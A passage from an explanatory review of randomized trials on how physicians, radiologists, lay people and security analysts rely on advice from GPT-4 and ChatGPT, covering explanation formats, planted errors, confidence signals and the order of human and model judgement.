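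Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the steps as with a bare diagnosis. This is the best evidence that the format itself helped. But when they kept only the cases in which the advice was equally correct in all three formats, the steps had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% without help. These percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, and are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all eight. The second check therefore provides almost no evidence about catching errors.

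The ranked list still looks like a bad format. In three of the seven cases where its top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was in second place, yet radiologists mostly followed the top one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete and discourages readers from thinking of others. However, the list had a different set of wrong answers from the other formats, and those answers may simply have been more tempting.

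Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking them would have had no reason to prefer the steps.

### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

The systems in these two studies made the errors themselves. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore planted errors instead, which makes their effect easier to measure. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

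Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

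The effect of reading a flawed recommendation was probably larger than the 14-point loss. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points per case with flawed advice.

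It is less clear whether this was automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A misleading referral letter may also lead a physician to the wrong diagnosis, and that would not be called a bias towards machines. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, provides for only two groups, both with ChatGPT's advice, so the trial can't show whether the same wrong advice from another source would have had the same effect.

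Giving another group the same flawed text, presented as a human colleague's opinion, would show whether the harm depends on believing that a machine wrote it. Ideally, researchers would use four groups, with sound or flawed text attributed to either ChatGPT or a colleague. If flawed text lowered scores by 14 points under both names, the problem would be misinformation in general. If it lowered them by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and 6 under a colleague's, the other 8 points would be due to the belief that a machine had written it. The drop could also be larger under a colleague's name, since some physicians may trust a colleague more.

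The trial also needed a group with no advice, to separate the benefit of sound advice from the harm of flawed advice. Suppose unaided physicians would score 75% on the three affected cases, sound advice raises this to 85%, and flawed advice lowers it to 57%. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 28 points, but 10 of those points are benefit and only 18 are harm. A hospital deciding whether to introduce ChatGPT needs both numbers.

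The remedy depends on why the physician was wrong. Warning physicians about machine-written text will not help much if they are equally bad at spotting errors in any confidently written text.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the physicians saw planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a rating and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

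The rating was the average from three language models of different families, so it was in effect a jury's score. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, the signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 70% and 60% would average 75% and produce a red signal.

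Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that showing experts a model-generated score as they make a decision can improve how they use a model's advice. The real benefit could still be trivial, since the interval extends down to 1.4 points.

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured signal together, so either could be responsible for any effect. It also had no group with colours assigned at random, so it can't rule out that any warning would make physicians read more carefully, in which case the jury's judgement would add little. The registered outcome covers all six cases, so a higher score could come from rejecting bad advice or from accepting good advice more readily.

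Planted errors are probably a favourable test for the signal. A person had altered the advice, so the three models were not especially likely to share the mistake. When ChatGPT makes its own error, the other models may share it, and the signal could then be orange or even green. A physician who has learned to trust the colours might check such a recommendation less carefully than a physician who saw no signal.

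The error rate in the trial was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, since half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the signal is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. At the trial's error rate, 80% of red signals would mark wrong recommendations. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, about 17% of red signals would, and physicians might start to ignore them. A hospital should therefore test the signal on its own mix of cases before relying on it.

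### Who goes first

Crowdworkers in the labelling experiment gave answers closer to a model's suggestion when they saw it first, and physicians may do the same. Xu and colleagues report that when the program was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its answer before giving their own. Across all the photographs, however, final accuracy was almost the same in either order. The program was usually right, so the benefit of following it could offset the harm.

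The experiment's evidence about physicians and written explanations is thin. The share of physicians who deferred to the program was 19 percentage points higher when the explanation came first. Each of the eight combinations of help and order contained about 19 physicians, so 19 points is a difference of about four people. Order was also not the only difference, because people who began with the program's answer made their final decision with it hidden, while the others made theirs with it on the screen.

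*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no clear harm from letting the model analyse a case before the clinician did. The trial gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to work with clinicians. In one group GPT-4 analysed the case first, and in the other the clinician did. GPT-4 then compared the two analyses, listed where they disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when GPT-4 went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources such as reference works.

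The 3-point difference between the two orders has a 95% interval of −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when GPT-4 went first. This is compatible with the dermatology results, because GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average clinician, the trial contained no planted errors, and starting from good advice is usually an advantage. When GPT-4 went second, clinicians' scores for these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they read its analysis and fell in 8%.

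The order also affected GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 had. A clinician who enters three diagnoses and gets the same three back may take this as confirmation, though GPT-4 has probably just built on what it was given. To get an independent second opinion, the clinician should write down a diagnosis first but not show it to the model until the model has answered.

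Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the program's. This protects their own judgement but may make the program less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy, while suggestions that came after a first diagnosis barely helped. The best order therefore depends on how often the model is right compared with the clinician, and on how much worse it is to accept a wrong suggestion than to reject a correct one.

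### Security specialists

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, studied 139 people who used an AI system to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Participants who knew cybersecurity reported less trust in the system after using it with explanations. Explanations didn't make the work feel harder or improve performance.

Comments from the participants suggest that their trust fell because the explanations showed them where the system's criteria for a suspicious domain differed from their own. For example, a specialist who blocks newly registered domains may lose confidence in a system that cites the spelling of the name, even if both are useful signs. Lower trust is an improvement only if participants mainly distrust the system's wrong answers, and the lack of any gain in performance suggests that they didn't.

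In contrast, *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), which surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 security analysts, found that participants were willing to accept a system's output with an explanation even when the system was less accurate. Both results can be true, because this one is about what people say they would accept, while the other is about how people felt and performed after using a particular system. For a security team deciding whether to add explanations, measured performance is more relevant than either attitude.

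### Why the results differ

These experiments don't measure the same effect. Each compares its main result with a different alternative, and the share of wrong advice varies widely.

| Experiment | Compared with | Wrong advice | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, lay people | Answers without help | 17% | GPT-4V |
| Dermatology, physicians | Answers without help | about 21% | GPT-4V |
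| Radiology | Radiologists without a model's help | 20% to 35% | GPT-4 |
| First Lahore trial | Physicians with sound advice | 50% | ChatGPT-4o, with planted errors |
| Second Lahore trial | Physicians with the same advice but no signals | 50% | ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors |

Advice can help or harm depending only on how often it is wrong. The lay people in the dermatology study gained 7.7 points from predictions with written explanations when the program was right 83% of the time. If they had reacted in the same way to a program that was right 95% of the time, they would have gained about 12 points, and if it was right half the time, they would have lost about 4. The findings that flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in Lahore and that GPT-4 raised radiologists' scores are therefore compatible.

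Expertise also depends on the task. A radiologist can look at the scan and see whether GPT-4 has described it correctly. Primary care physicians are medical experts, but they were right about one photograph in nine, so they often couldn't tell whether an explanation fitted the disease. In Fok and Weld's terms, the explanation of the scan is easier to verify. Yet the radiologists were willing to follow correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasons, which shows that people who can check an explanation don't always do so. Nobody has given dermatologists and primary care physicians the same explanations of the same cases, which would separate the reader's knowledge from the difficulty of the task.

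All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones in use in late 2026. The radiologists took part in November 2025, but Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so following them works better on average. But their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, and experts who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

Better models also make the experiments harder to run. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a set of 20 contains one error on average, and a study would need 80 cases per radiologist to include four errors, the number GPT-4 made when it gave step-by-step reasons. Researchers can select cases that the model gets wrong or plant errors, as Qazi's group did. But participants who notice that every second recommendation is wrong will probably become warier than they would be at work, so such experiments may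 underestimate how often experts accept a rare error.
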